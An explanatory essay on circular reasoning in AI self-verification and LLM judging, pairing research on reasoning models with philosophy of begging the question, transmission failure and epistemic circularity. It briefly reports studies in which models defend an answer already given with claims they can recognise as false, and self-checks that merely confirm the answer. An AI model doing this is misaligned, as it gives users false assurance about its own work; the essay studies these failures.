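# Circular reasoning and self-verification in reasoning models and LLM judges

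## What does it mean for a model to check its own answer?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Some of those steps are usually attempts to check whether the answer is correct, which is called self-verification. The model might repeat a calculation, substitute the result back into the problem, or do little more than remark that everything looks right. Language models also grade other language models' answers, in quantities too large for people to read. In both cases, people rely on an answer because a model approved it, but the approval is only as reliable as the information used in the check. If the check takes its premises from the answer, it may pass even when the answer is wrong.

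### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) expresses the same process in terms of whole reasoning steps. For a problem x and a solution in three steps, the probability of the solution is

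P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

where the vertical bar means "given". Each step depends on the problem and on every step before it. If the model states its answer in step two and checks it in step three, the answer is part of the input that produces the check.

The model also cannot erase what it has written. Each token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) identifies this as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation, because an early slip can affect all later choices. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) repeats an older name for the problem, "self-delusion", in which the model treats its own earlier output as input to predict from, so its errors carry forward. A model can write that it has made a mistake and start again, as reasoning models do, but the mistaken lines stay in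 the input beside the retraction.

### A tank with two pipes

A 240-litre tank has an inlet that can fill it in 6 hours and a drain that can empty it in 8. If both are open, how long does the empty tank take to fill? The inlet adds 40 litres an hour and the drain removes 30, so the tank gains 10 litres an hour and is full after 24 hours.

Suppose a model mistakes the drain for a second inlet. It adds the two rates to get 70 litres an hour, divides 240 by 70, and answers about 3.43 hours. It then checks its work, which could go one of two ways.

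Check A reads: "70 litres an hour for 3.43 hours gives 240." The tank holds 240 litres, so the check passes. But the figure of 70 comes from the solution, not the problem. This makes it an answer-derived premise, meaning a statement used in a check that was taken from the answer or solution being checked. Any other rate would also pass, because for any rate r the model would have answered 240/r hours, and r times 240/r is always 240. Check A can therefore catch an error in the division, but not the mistake about the drain.

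Check B tests the answer against the original question. In 3.43 hours the inlet brings in about 137 litres and the drain takes out about 103, which leaves 34 litres in a tank that should hold 240, so the check fails. The correct answer, 24 hours, passes because 960 litres come in, 720 go out, and 240 remain. Check A passes for both answers, using 70 litres an hour for the wrong one and 10 for the correct one, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

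The model can do either check. The question is still in its input, a few lines above the wrong answer, and nothing in the way it generates text rules out check B. But the earlier text can change how likely the model is to do each check, and how likely it is to misread the drain again.

### What a wrong answer does to the text after it

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that models can defend an answer they have already given with claims they can recognise as false. The researchers built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often stated a wrong answer and then explained it with at least one false claim. When tested on those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

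Those models are old and neither was a reasoning model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 11 reasoning models. They gave each model a problem with a wrong draft solution and asked it to verify the draft, then write a new solution. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20% lower than when the model saw only the problem, but the effect varied widely. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 barely changed (88.8% to 88.1%). On 21 problems from another competition, GPT-5 fell from 91% to 85%. Labelling the draft as wrong in the prompt did not restore accuracy on most of the benchmarks where the researchers tried it. The drafts came from the strongest open models on each task, so in many cases a model was recovering from another model's error.

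Something similar happens within a single long factual answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that open Qwen3 models were more likely to make an unsupported claim immediately after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two probabilities rose with model size, from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters, even though the larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall.

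Contrary evidence comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which had models keep a running total over many turns of a conversation and planted wrong totals in the record of the earlier turns. Ordinary models made more errors at turn 100 as the share of planted errors went up. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not, even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers noticed in the reasoning traces that these models did not refer back to their previous answers, which may be why the planted errors did no harm. It's doubtful that this protection extends to self-checking, because a model has to refer back to its answer to check it.

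Does it matter that the wrong text is the model's own? Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. He defined the "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

so a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%, and several reasoning models tend to produce a word of that kind unprompted when they continue from an error.

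Planted errors are a special case, however, because the model would often never have made them. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from the user. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. So the fact that an error is the model's own explains a small part of why models leave errors uncorrected when none are planted. The model may not know enough to recognize the rest as errors.

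### One chain, a fresh prompt, or a separate judge

Most self-verification happens inside one chain of thought, where the model reaches a candidate answer and keeps writing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) call everything after the first candidate answer "reflection". They found that over 90% of reflections in eight reasoning models were confirmatory, meaning they left the answer unchanged. That definition covers any text after the first answer, whether or not it tests anything. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses a stricter definition. Its labelling instructions count a sentence as a recheck only if it evaluates something the model has already stated and performs or begins an actual verification, such as recomputing a figure, plugging a value back in, or testing a constraint. This excludes "Let me think again" but includes Check A, so even the stricter definition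 leaves open where a check gets its premises.

A second arrangement is to copy the finished answer into a new prompt and ask the same model to review it. The new prompt contains none of the reasoning that led to the answer. In the tank problem, it would leave out the line "the combined rate is 70 litres an hour", unless that line was part of the copied answer.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, measured how much it helps to review work in a fresh session. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them under several conditions. He scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. The fresh session's advantage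 over the second review is statistically solid, but its advantage over the single review is not. Song had earlier claimed that it was, but withdrew the claim after he found that he couldn't verify the records of one run. All the scores are low, and the fresh-session review found only about 27% of the errors.

The gains from a new prompt are probably limited, partly because the model is still the same. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) drew 20 separate solutions per question from the same model and looked at the questions where the majority answer was wrong. The wrong solutions clustered on one answer far more than they would have if spread evenly, and on many questions all of them gave the same wrong answer. If the wording of the tank problem leads a model to read "drain" as a second inlet, the model may well misread it again in a clean session.

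In the remaining arrangement, the grader is an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs, usually those of other language models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes such judges as replacing human graders, often with a rubric that states what an answer must contain to earn each score. It advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

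Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, put the definition in a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item to grade, C is the context (instructions, a rubric, perhaps earlier conversation), ⊕ combines the two into one prompt, and P is the judge model. The verdict E can be a score, a yes or no, a preference between two answers, or a choice from a list. Like any other language model, P works token by token, so the verdict depends on whatever is in the prompt. If the judge receives only the tank question and the answer "3.43 hours", it has to work out the flow itself, but if it also receives the full solution, it has already read about a combined rate of 70 litres an hour when it starts writing.

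### What to compare the answer with

Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the model. For the tank, it is 24 hours. Benchmarks come with ground truth. A reference answer is one that an evaluator gives a judge to use as the standard. Outside benchmarks there is often no ground truth, which is why people ask models to check their own answers. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that even advanced reasoning models that produce high-quality solutions often struggle to assess them when no ground truth is available.

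An external verifier is a checker whose verdict does not depend on the model being checked, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. For questions with a numerical answer, a short program that compares the model's answer with the known one is enough, and Kang and colleagues scored candidate answers with a rule-based checker of this sort. A checker that the model writes itself may not be independent, because it can contain the model's own mistake. A simulation of the tank that adds 40 litres and subtracts 30 every hour will expose the wrong answer, but if the model writes the simulation and treats both pipes as inlets, the program will run without errors and show a full tank after 3.43 hours.

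Comparing final answers can also miss errors. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a solution can contain invalid steps and still reach the right result. In the tank problem, a model might answer 24 hours because 24 is the smallest number divisible by both 6 and 8. The answer is correct, but the method is wrong. If the drain took 10 hours instead of 8, the same method would give 30 hours, when the tank would be full after 15.

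Process reward models address this because they are trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* scores each step by the probability that it is correct, assuming the earlier ones are, and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If the wrong tank solution has four steps, the scores might be 0.99 for the inlet's rate, 0.98 for the drain's rate, 0.05 for adding the two, and 0.99 for the division. The product is about 0.05, and the low score is on the step that introduced the error. The division still scores high because it follows correctly from the step before. Multiplying suits solutions without backtracking, but when a solution does backtrack, as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes, a later step may repair an earlier mistake and a plain product would still lower the solution's score. The scores are also a trained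 model's estimates, so they can be wrong in ways that a proof checker's verdict cannot.

### Three things called "circular"

Writers on these subjects use one word for three different faults.

An argument is circular when the support for one of its premises depends on its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the clearest case, in which the premise restates the conclusion in different words.

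An argument that a source of beliefs is reliable is circular when its premises come from that same source, as when someone uses a model's own judgment to support its verdicts. Philosophers call this epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces this sense of the term to William Alston, who set out the problem in a paper of the same name (Alston, 1986).

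*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to describe reasoning models that get stuck in a loop, where the text they have just written causes them to write it again.

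## What makes an argument circular?

People have studied circular arguments since Aristotle. The traditional name for the fault is *petitio principii*, Latin for "asking for the starting point", or "begging the question" in English. The name comes from a kind of formal debate in which a questioner had to build a case from an opponent's answers. A questioner who asked the opponent to grant the point in dispute was asking for what he was supposed to prove.

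### Aristotle's account

Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, treats begging the question as one of several ways to fail at a proof. Other ways include drawing a conclusion that does not follow and using premises as doubtful as the conclusion. Someone begs the question when he "tries to prove what is not self-evident by means of itself". Aristotle thought that we know some first principles through themselves and everything else through something more certain, so proofs naturally run from the more certain to the less certain.

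Someone can argue in a circle by assuming the conclusion outright or by relying on it indirectly. For example, they might prove A from B and B from C, when the natural way to prove C is from A. Aristotle's example is people who think they are constructing parallel lines but rely on facts that nobody could demonstrate unless the parallels existed. They establish only that a thing is so if it is so, and by that standard everything would be self-evident.

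For debates, Aristotle's *Topics* lists five ways in which people appear to beg the question:

- asking for the point itself, perhaps in different words
- asking for a general claim that covers it
- asking for particular cases of a general claim that one has to prove
- asking for the conclusion in pieces, such as first that medicine is the science of health and then that it is the science of disease
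- asking for a statement that necessarily goes with it, such as that a square's side is incommensurable with its diagonal, when the task is to show that the diagonal is incommensurable with the side.

The second item is awkward because deriving a particular case from a general claim is ordinary deduction. Aristotle called the *Prior Analytics* account the true one and the *Topics* account a matter of general opinion. Basu (1986) reports Richard Robinson's suggestion that the two accounts are incompatible in *A Question of Begging*.

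### Valid but useless

An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false while its premises are true. "p, therefore p" meets this standard, since p can't be both true and false. If p is true, the argument is also sound, meaning it is valid and has true premises, so it has no flaw by the standards of deductive logic.

Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, looks for the fault in how people use a circular argument. In one of his examples, Kyle asks Paris to prove that the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand, and she replies that it is in New Zealand, therefore it is in New Zealand. Kyle doubts the conclusion, so he also doubts the premise, which is the same statement. An argument is supposed to remove doubt about its conclusion by starting from premises that the other person accepts or can come to accept. Walton calls this its probative function, and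 Paris's argument can't perform it.

In a sense, the premises of every valid argument already contain its conclusion, so defining circularity this way would make every valid argument circular. *Pathological Circularity* holds that all good arguments are indeed weakly circular, and that a circular argument is faulty when it relies on an assumption the audience cannot accept without further argument.

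Whether an argument is circular depends on where the support for its premise comes from, not on whether the premise contains the conclusion. *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who sees that there are exactly 25 people in a room and concludes that there are fewer than 100. The premise guarantees the conclusion, but he learned the premise by looking and didn't have to know the conclusion first.

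McKeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, argues that nobody can infer a statement from itself. To infer a conclusion is to come to believe it, or to believe it more firmly, because one believes the premises, and a belief can't cause or strengthen itself. This is plausible for beliefs, but an answer a language model has already written can cause it to write the same answer again, without giving any reason for it.

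### Restating the conclusion and depending on it

Walton, following Woods and Walton (1975) in *Petitio principii*, distinguishes two forms of circular argument. In equivalency circularity, a premise means the same as the conclusion. The textbook example, from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, is the argument that unbounded freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest that everyone be perfectly free to express his sentiments. Lander University's *Petitio Principii*, a teaching page on the fallacy, disputes this example on the grounds that "the State" and "the community" do not refer to the same thing.

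In dependency circularity, the premise differs from the conclusion, but the argument for the premise relies on the conclusion. Walton's example is a conversation at a bank. The manager asks Smith for a credit reference, and Smith says that his friend Jones will vouch for him. The manager asks how he can know that Jones is trustworthy, and Smith assures him that Jones is. "Jones can be trusted" does not mean the same as "Smith can be trusted", but the manager has only Smith's word for it, so he would already have to trust Smith to accept it.

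The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan held that every real case of begging the question has a premise, or part of one, that is identical to the conclusion. Woods and Walton (1978), in *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues*, reply that many circular arguments have the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". Suppose Smith says, "Either the moon is made of cheese or I am honest. The moon is not made of cheese. Therefore I am honest." Neither premise, nor any part that he asserts separately, is identical to the conclusion. The argument is still circular, because the only reason to accept the first premise is that Smith is honest.

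Under Woods and Walton's condition, which covers such cases, an argument is circular for a person who would have to know the conclusion to know that some premise is true. The same argument can be circular for one listener and not for another. For example, it isn't circular for a manager who has known Jones for years and doesn't need Smith's assurance.

### A definition on a graph

McKeon's definition is similar, but allows for arguments with many steps. He calls a set of premises circular if the conclusion is itself one of the premises someone would have to accept in order to accept it, either directly or as support for other premises. We can make this precise with a graph. Each statement is a point, and statements that mean the same thing share a point. Arrows run from the premises of each inference to its conclusion. Starting points are statements the person accepts without needing any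 of the argument.

Let S be the set of starting points. The supported statements are built up in stages:

G₀ = S

Gₙ₊₁ = Gₙ, plus every statement that has an inference leading to it whose premises are all in Gₙ

The process stops when a stage adds nothing new, and the final set is G. Every statement in G can be supported without relying on itself, because it was added using only statements already in the set. Support for a statement is circular when the statement is outside G and tracing back its unsupported premises leads to the statement again. Such a statement can't be reached from the starting points without assuming it first.

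A statement can also be outside G because of a gap, where the argument uses a premise that is neither accepted nor argued for. But if the argument is finite and offers some support for every statement that isn't a starting point, any failure must involve a circle. A statement outside G has at least one premise outside G, which in turn has a premise outside G, and so on. Since the argument is finite, this chain eventually repeats a statement.

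*All* the premises must be in G, because if we only looked for a path of arrows from a starting point to the conclusion, we would miss some circular arguments. In the bank example, the manager can confirm by telephone that Jones will vouch for Smith, so that statement is a starting point, and an arrow runs from it to "Smith can be trusted". But the inference also needs "Jones can be trusted", which rests on Smith's word and so on Smith's being trustworthy. So neither "Smith can be trusted" nor "Jones can be trusted" is in G.

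Now suppose the bank's records show that Jones has repaid every loan for twenty years. "Jones can be trusted" enters G through the records, and "Smith can be trusted" follows at the next stage. Smith still vouches for Jones, so the graph still contains a cycle, but it is harmless. Walton discusses a graph of this shape and calls it circular, but says it does not seem to beg the question. He suspects that the diagram alone can't settle such cases, and that one needs to know how people are using the argument. In the definition above, we use that information to choose the starting points.

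The manager should still not treat Smith's word as extra evidence about Jones. The manager trusts Smith only because he trusts Jones, so counting Smith's assurance would mean counting the loan records twice.

The starting points can also change during a conversation. Woods and Walton describe a dialogue in which White asks why A is true, Black cites B, and White accepts A. White then withdraws B and asks why it is true, and Black cites A. In 1978 they counted this as circular. Walton later argued that it is not fallacious, because withdrawing B cancels Black's first argument and White still accepts A. This seems too generous unless White has some other reason to believe A. If B was the only reason, White should have given up A as well, so Black can't use A to support B.

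### When justification does not reach the conclusion

Some arguments fail in a similar way even though their premises don't include the conclusion. In these arguments, the evidence for a premise is good evidence only if one already has reason to believe the conclusion. Philosophers study these cases under the heading of transmission, the passing of justification from premise to conclusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives three conditions. A person's justification for p, based on evidence e, transmits to a conclusion q if and only if:

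1. the person has justification for believing p based on e;
2. the person knows that q is deducible from p;
3. the person has justification for believing q *in virtue of* conditions 1 and 2.

In an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright, we learn that Jones has eaten a large risotto of poisonous toadstools. This justifies believing that he has absorbed a lethal dose, which in turn justifies believing that he will soon die. Our reason for expecting his death comes from our reason for believing he absorbed a lethal dose, so all three conditions hold.

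The third condition separates transmission from a weaker principle called closure. According to closure, anyone who has justification for p and knows that p entails q also has justification for q. Closure lets that justification come from anywhere, whereas transmission requires at least some of it to come through p. For example, suppose you are on a train to Edinburgh and see the station sign for Newcastle, in England. Five minutes later, the ticket inspector says that you are not yet in Scotland. The sign had already given you reason to believe that you were not in Edinburgh, and the inspector's remark gives you another.

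Wright's best-known example of transmission failure involves Jessica and Jocelyn, twins whom you know you can't tell apart:

- Evidence: this girl looks just like Jessica.
- Premise: this girl is Jessica.
- Conclusion: this girl is not Jocelyn.

The premise that the girl is Jessica entails the conclusion that she isn't Jocelyn, but her appearance is only a reason to think she is Jessica if you already have reason to think she isn't Jocelyn. If you know that Jocelyn is abroad, you have justification for both the premise and the conclusion, so closure holds. But your reason for ruling out Jocelyn is that she is abroad, and the argument adds nothing to it. If you have no reason to rule out Jocelyn, the girl's appearance doesn't justify the premise. Either way, justification does not pass from the premise to the conclusion.

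Suppose you meet a girl at random from a school of 100, where the twins Jessica and Jocelyn look like each other and like nobody else. Before you see her face, there is a 1% chance that she is Jessica and a 99% chance that she is not Jocelyn. When you see that she looks just like Jessica, only the twins remain possible, and both probabilities become 50%. The evidence makes the premise that she is Jessica much more probable and the conclusion that she is not Jocelyn much less probable, even though the conclusion follows from the premise.

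Wright generalizes the example in what he calls the information-dependence template. Often, evidence e justifies p only for someone who has certain background information i. Seeing a kettle boil justifies believing that its contents are at about 100°C only if you know that the liquid is water and that you are near sea level. If p entails part of i, the justification that e provides for p does not transmit to that part. With the twins, e is the girl's appearance, p is that she is Jessica, and the part of i that p entails is that she is not Jocelyn.

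The argument works if the evidence changes. Suppose that instead of relying on her appearance, you look at her passport, which identifies her as Jessica. The passport is a good reason to believe the premise even if you haven't already ruled out Jocelyn, so the justification passes to the conclusion. If each twin carries her sister's passport one time in a hundred, the probability that the girl is not Jocelyn rises from 50% to 99%. The premise and conclusion are the same as before, so we can't tell whether an argument transmits justification without also knowing the evidence for its premise.

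New evidence, such as the passport, can repair an argument for some conclusions but not for others. If the girl is Jessica, then she is not Jocelyn carrying Jessica's passport. The passport can't support that second conclusion, because it would look the same whichever girl carried it.

Philosophers disagree about how much the template rules out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument that fits the template cannot give someone a first justification for the conclusion, or an additional independent one. But Wright, and separately Luca Moretti and Tommaso Piazza, have described arguments that fit the template and still seem to strengthen a justification the person already had.

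Philosophers also disagree about which arguments are circular. G. E. Moore argued that because he had a hand, at least one material object existed. Some philosophers say this argument can never justify its conclusion. Others say it can, but that it can't persuade anyone who doubts that material objects exist. Most writers now accept that justifying a conclusion differs from removing doubt about it. An argument can therefore fail Walton's test, which concerns doubt, and still transmit justification to its conclusion.

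### Loops that may be acceptable

Some loops are explanations rather than arguments. In another of Walton's examples, an economist says that a state is in recession because people are leaving, that they are leaving because taxes are too high, and that taxes are high because of the unemployment the recession has caused. She is describing feedback between causes and effects, which is common. Her explanation would be a circular argument only if she were using it to prove that there is a recession.

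Mathematicians also use loops deliberately. To show that three statements A, B and C are equivalent, they often prove that A implies B, B implies C and C implies A. This proves that the statements are all true or all false, but not which.

Coherentism, a more ambitious defence of loops, holds that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, rather than by resting on starting points that need no support. Lander University describes a related idea, the "virtuous circle", in which the statements of a theory or world view depend on one another and each follows from others. A coherentist would reject the graph definition above, because that definition requires starting points for anything to count as supported.

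The standard objection is that a set of statements can fit together perfectly and still be false, as in a carefully plotted novel. Two incompatible systems can also be equally coherent. According to Lander University, only an external standard, presumably an empirical one, can resolve a dispute between two such systems.

Agreement can still be good evidence, as with witnesses to a crime. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects and two witnesses, each of whom names the culprit half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If they independently name the same person, the probability that they are right is 90%. If the second witness just repeats what the first one said, it is 50%. And if both are guessing, so that each is right one time in ten, their agreement leaves the probability at 10%. Agreement helps in the first case because each witness is already somewhat reliable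 and didn't copy the other. That support comes from outside the loop, so the example does little to show that coherence is enough by itself.

Logic allows some proofs to loop. In an ordinary proof, every line of reasoning goes back to axioms or assumptions, but in a cyclic proof it may instead go back to the statement being proved, as long as some measure gets smaller on every pass and cannot shrink forever.

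A proof that every whole number from 0 upwards is even or odd can start with zero, which is even. Any other number n is one more than n − 1, so n is odd if n − 1 is even, and even if n − 1 is odd. This step relies on the original claim about a smaller number. That is legitimate because each repetition of the step lowers the number by one, so it must eventually reach zero. If the claim were false for some number, it would also be false for every smaller number, including zero, where we know it is true.

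Without the condition, the same method would prove false claims. For example, if n + 1 is at most 100, then n is at most 100. This step is correct, but it relies on the same claim about the next number. If any such loop were allowed, we could conclude that every whole number is at most 100. The argument fails because the number goes up on each pass, so the reasoning never reaches a case that has been settled independently.

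A sound cyclic proof therefore isn't circular by the graph definition. The loop is in the general proof, and applying that proof to a particular number unrolls the loop into a chain of different statements, none of which supports itself. For example, the claim that 3 is even or odd depends on the same claim about 2, which depends on the claim about 1, which depends on the claim about 0.

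## Can a source of beliefs show that it is itself reliable?

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote that if people doubt a man's honesty, it is ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. He would say he was honest whether he was or not. Reid thought that anyone who uses reasoning to prove that human reasoning can be trusted makes the same mistake, because the proof itself uses reasoning.

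### Alston's track-record argument

William Alston took up Reid's problem in 1986. He used "source of belief" to mean a habit of forming certain beliefs in response to certain inputs, such as believing that there is a tree in front of you when you seem to see one. A source is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it, even if it would fail in a world run by a deceiving demon.

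The simplest way to show that sense perception is reliable is to look at its record:

1. At one time, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ is true.
2. At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ is true.
3. The same goes for 97% of a large and carefully chosen sample.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

Suppose one of these beliefs is that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Alston could check by looking, but then he would be relying on perception. If he set up a camera, someone would have to look at the photographs. He imagines an ecology advanced enough to infer that the goldfinch is there, as astronomers inferred Neptune before anyone had seen it, but that science would also rest on observations. Pointing out that perception helps people make successful predictions doesn't avoid the problem, because they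 have to look to see whether the predictions came true.

Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

Alston distinguishes this fault from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. The premises of the track-record argument are about goldfinches and trees, and none of them states that perception is reliable. But if someone kept asking Alston why he accepted them, he would eventually have to answer that perception is reliable. He calls the fault epistemic because it arises from how humans learn about goldfinches, not from the argument's form or the meaning of its premises. A being that could learn about them without senses could give the same argument without circularity.

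### Why Alston thinks the argument can still work

If you need justification for believing that perception is reliable before you can justifiably believe the premises, the argument can't supply that justification. This is transmission failure. Alston denies that you need it beforehand. In his view, someone who seems to see a tree, and has no reason to distrust the appearance, is justified in believing that there is a tree. She acts as if perception is reliable, but she may never have thought about whether it is. Her justified beliefs about trees and birds can then give her a new justification for trusting perception.

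Alston defends this with a regress argument. Suppose seeming to see a tree isn't enough to justify believing a tree is there, and you also need a justified belief that such appearances are a good guide. By the same reasoning, the appearance and that belief together wouldn't be enough either. You would need another justified belief that the combination is a good guide, and so on forever. At some point a condition has to be enough just because it holds, and Alston asks why that condition shouldn't be the first one, seeming to see the tree.

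Alston accepts that the argument can't persuade someone who truly doubts perception, since that person will doubt the premises too. It also can't provide what he calls full reflective justification, which requires showing that a belief is justified, that every premise used to show this is justified, and so on. To show that his perceptual beliefs are justified, Alston would need a general principle about when such beliefs are justified. He thinks any such principle includes the claim that perception is reliable, so the argument would then use its conclusion as a premise and become logically circular. He concludes that nobody can have full reflective justification for any belief, but that people can do without it.

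In a 1993 passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston acknowledged a more damaging difficulty. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a track-record argument can show that it is. The gazer asks the ball what will happen, then asks it whether the prediction came true. Such arguments therefore can't separate sources that deserve trust from those that don't. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, quote a similar concession from 2006, that an argument that works if perception is reliable won't help anyone trying to find out whether it is.

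These concessions are consistent with Alston's original claim. Crystal balls aren't reliable, so the gazer's premises are unjustified, and her argument fails while the argument for perception succeeds. But neither she nor anyone else who relied on a single source could tell from the argument whether that source was reliable. Bondy (2011) thinks, in *Against epistemic circularity*, that this makes both arguments worthless. He compares them to smelling milk when you have a cold. The milk will smell the same to you whether it is fresh or sour, so the lack of a sour smell is no reason to think it is fresh, even if it is.

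Alston could reply that a belief's justification depends on where it came from, whether or not the believer can tell. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, tries to answer this reply while granting its view of justification. He argues that people can use crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings in track-record arguments for the reliability of those same sources, so it is unreasonable to expect conclusions reached in this way to be true. His answer depends on treating all such arguments as a single method. If track-record arguments from perception count as a separate method, and perception is reliable, that method leads to a true conclusion.

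### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 is harder to accept than Alston's, because it doesn't involve anything as fundamental as perception. Roxanne's car has a working fuel gauge, but she has no reason to believe that it works and no other way of knowing how much fuel is in the tank. One day she sees that it reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. She combines the two beliefs and notes that the reading was correct. She does this every day, whatever the gauge reads, and after many days concludes from its perfect record that it is reliable.

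Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. If the needle had been stuck at half, Roxanne would have recorded "half" as a correct reading every day and still concluded that the gauge was reliable. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge is in fact reliable, and so are Roxanne's eyesight and her use of induction, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified.

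Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that it is very difficult to accept Roxanne's beliefs about the fuel but reject her conclusion about the gauge. If she believes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can't sensibly stay undecided about whether the reading is correct. A broken gauge that picked one of five readings at random would have a (1/5)¹⁰ chance, or about one in ten million, of being right ten days in a row. So if she is justified in believing that all ten readings were correct, she is also justified in believing that the gauge works. Barnett concludes that she shouldn't have believed the readings in the first place.

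In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects many theories besides reliabilism. He called it the problem of easy knowledge, and it arises for any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before a person knows that the source is reliable. It can also arise without a track record. For example, someone sees a red wall, believes that it is red, and deduces that it isn't a white wall under a red light. The deduction is valid, but she hasn't checked the lighting.

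The obvious solution is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But this leads to an ancient sceptical puzzle called the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in two claims:

- We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
- We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs from it are true.

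Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick, but she would first need to know that dipsticks and her eyesight are reliable. People have a limited number of sources, so they must eventually return to one they have already used. If we must know that a source is reliable before we can learn anything from it, then nobody can know anything. If we reject that requirement, we seem to be left with easy knowledge.

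Some philosophers try to avoid the choice. Coherentists can say that Roxanne comes to know about the fuel and the gauge at the same time, once her beliefs fit together well enough. But James Van Cleve pointed out that her beliefs could come to fit together through the same steps, so she would gain this knowledge just as easily. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to trust a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence that they are reliable. This stops the regress without helping Roxanne, because a fuel gauge isn't one of those sources. But it also means accepting that nobody can earn the right to trust perception by investigating it.

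### Two ways for a source to support itself

Barnett distinguishes bootstrapping from a more direct procedure that he calls self-verification. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and believes him when he says yes. Barnett's use of "self-verification" is narrower than its use for a model's attempt to check its own answer.

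He thinks both procedures are bad because Roxanne and Raymond had no right to believe their sources about anything, including the sources' own reliability. He calls this view reductionist because it reduces the fault in circular reasoning to the more ordinary fault of trusting a source you have no reason to trust.

To make this precise, Barnett defines a source's expected reliability as the average of the possible values of its reliability, weighted by their probabilities:

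ER = Σ Pr(Rel = n%) × n%

If a source is equally likely to be always right or right half the time, its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. If it answers a yes-or-no question on which you had no opinion, and it isn't biased towards either answer, you should be 75% confident in its answer.

Bootstrapping produces false confidence because it treats the source's answers as certainly correct. Before the source answers, the chance that its answer will be correct is 75%. Afterwards the chance that it was correct is still 75%, so you have learned nothing about the source. But if you treat the answer as certainly correct, the probability that the source is always right rises from 50% to 67%, and after ten answers it reaches 99.9%, whatever those answers were.

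Self-verification is different because it can provide some evidence. Carol, another of Barnett's visitors, knows that a stranger is equally likely to be a knight or a fool. A knight would certainly claim to be a knight, whereas a fool would do so half the time. If the stranger makes the claim, the probability that he is a knight rises to

(100% × ½) / (100% × ½ + 50% × ½) = 2/3

If he instead claimed that another islander, also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, was a knight, Carol should be 3/4 confident that the claim is true. His claim about himself is less credible because a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, whereas a fool who is wrong about someone else sometimes calls a knight a fool.

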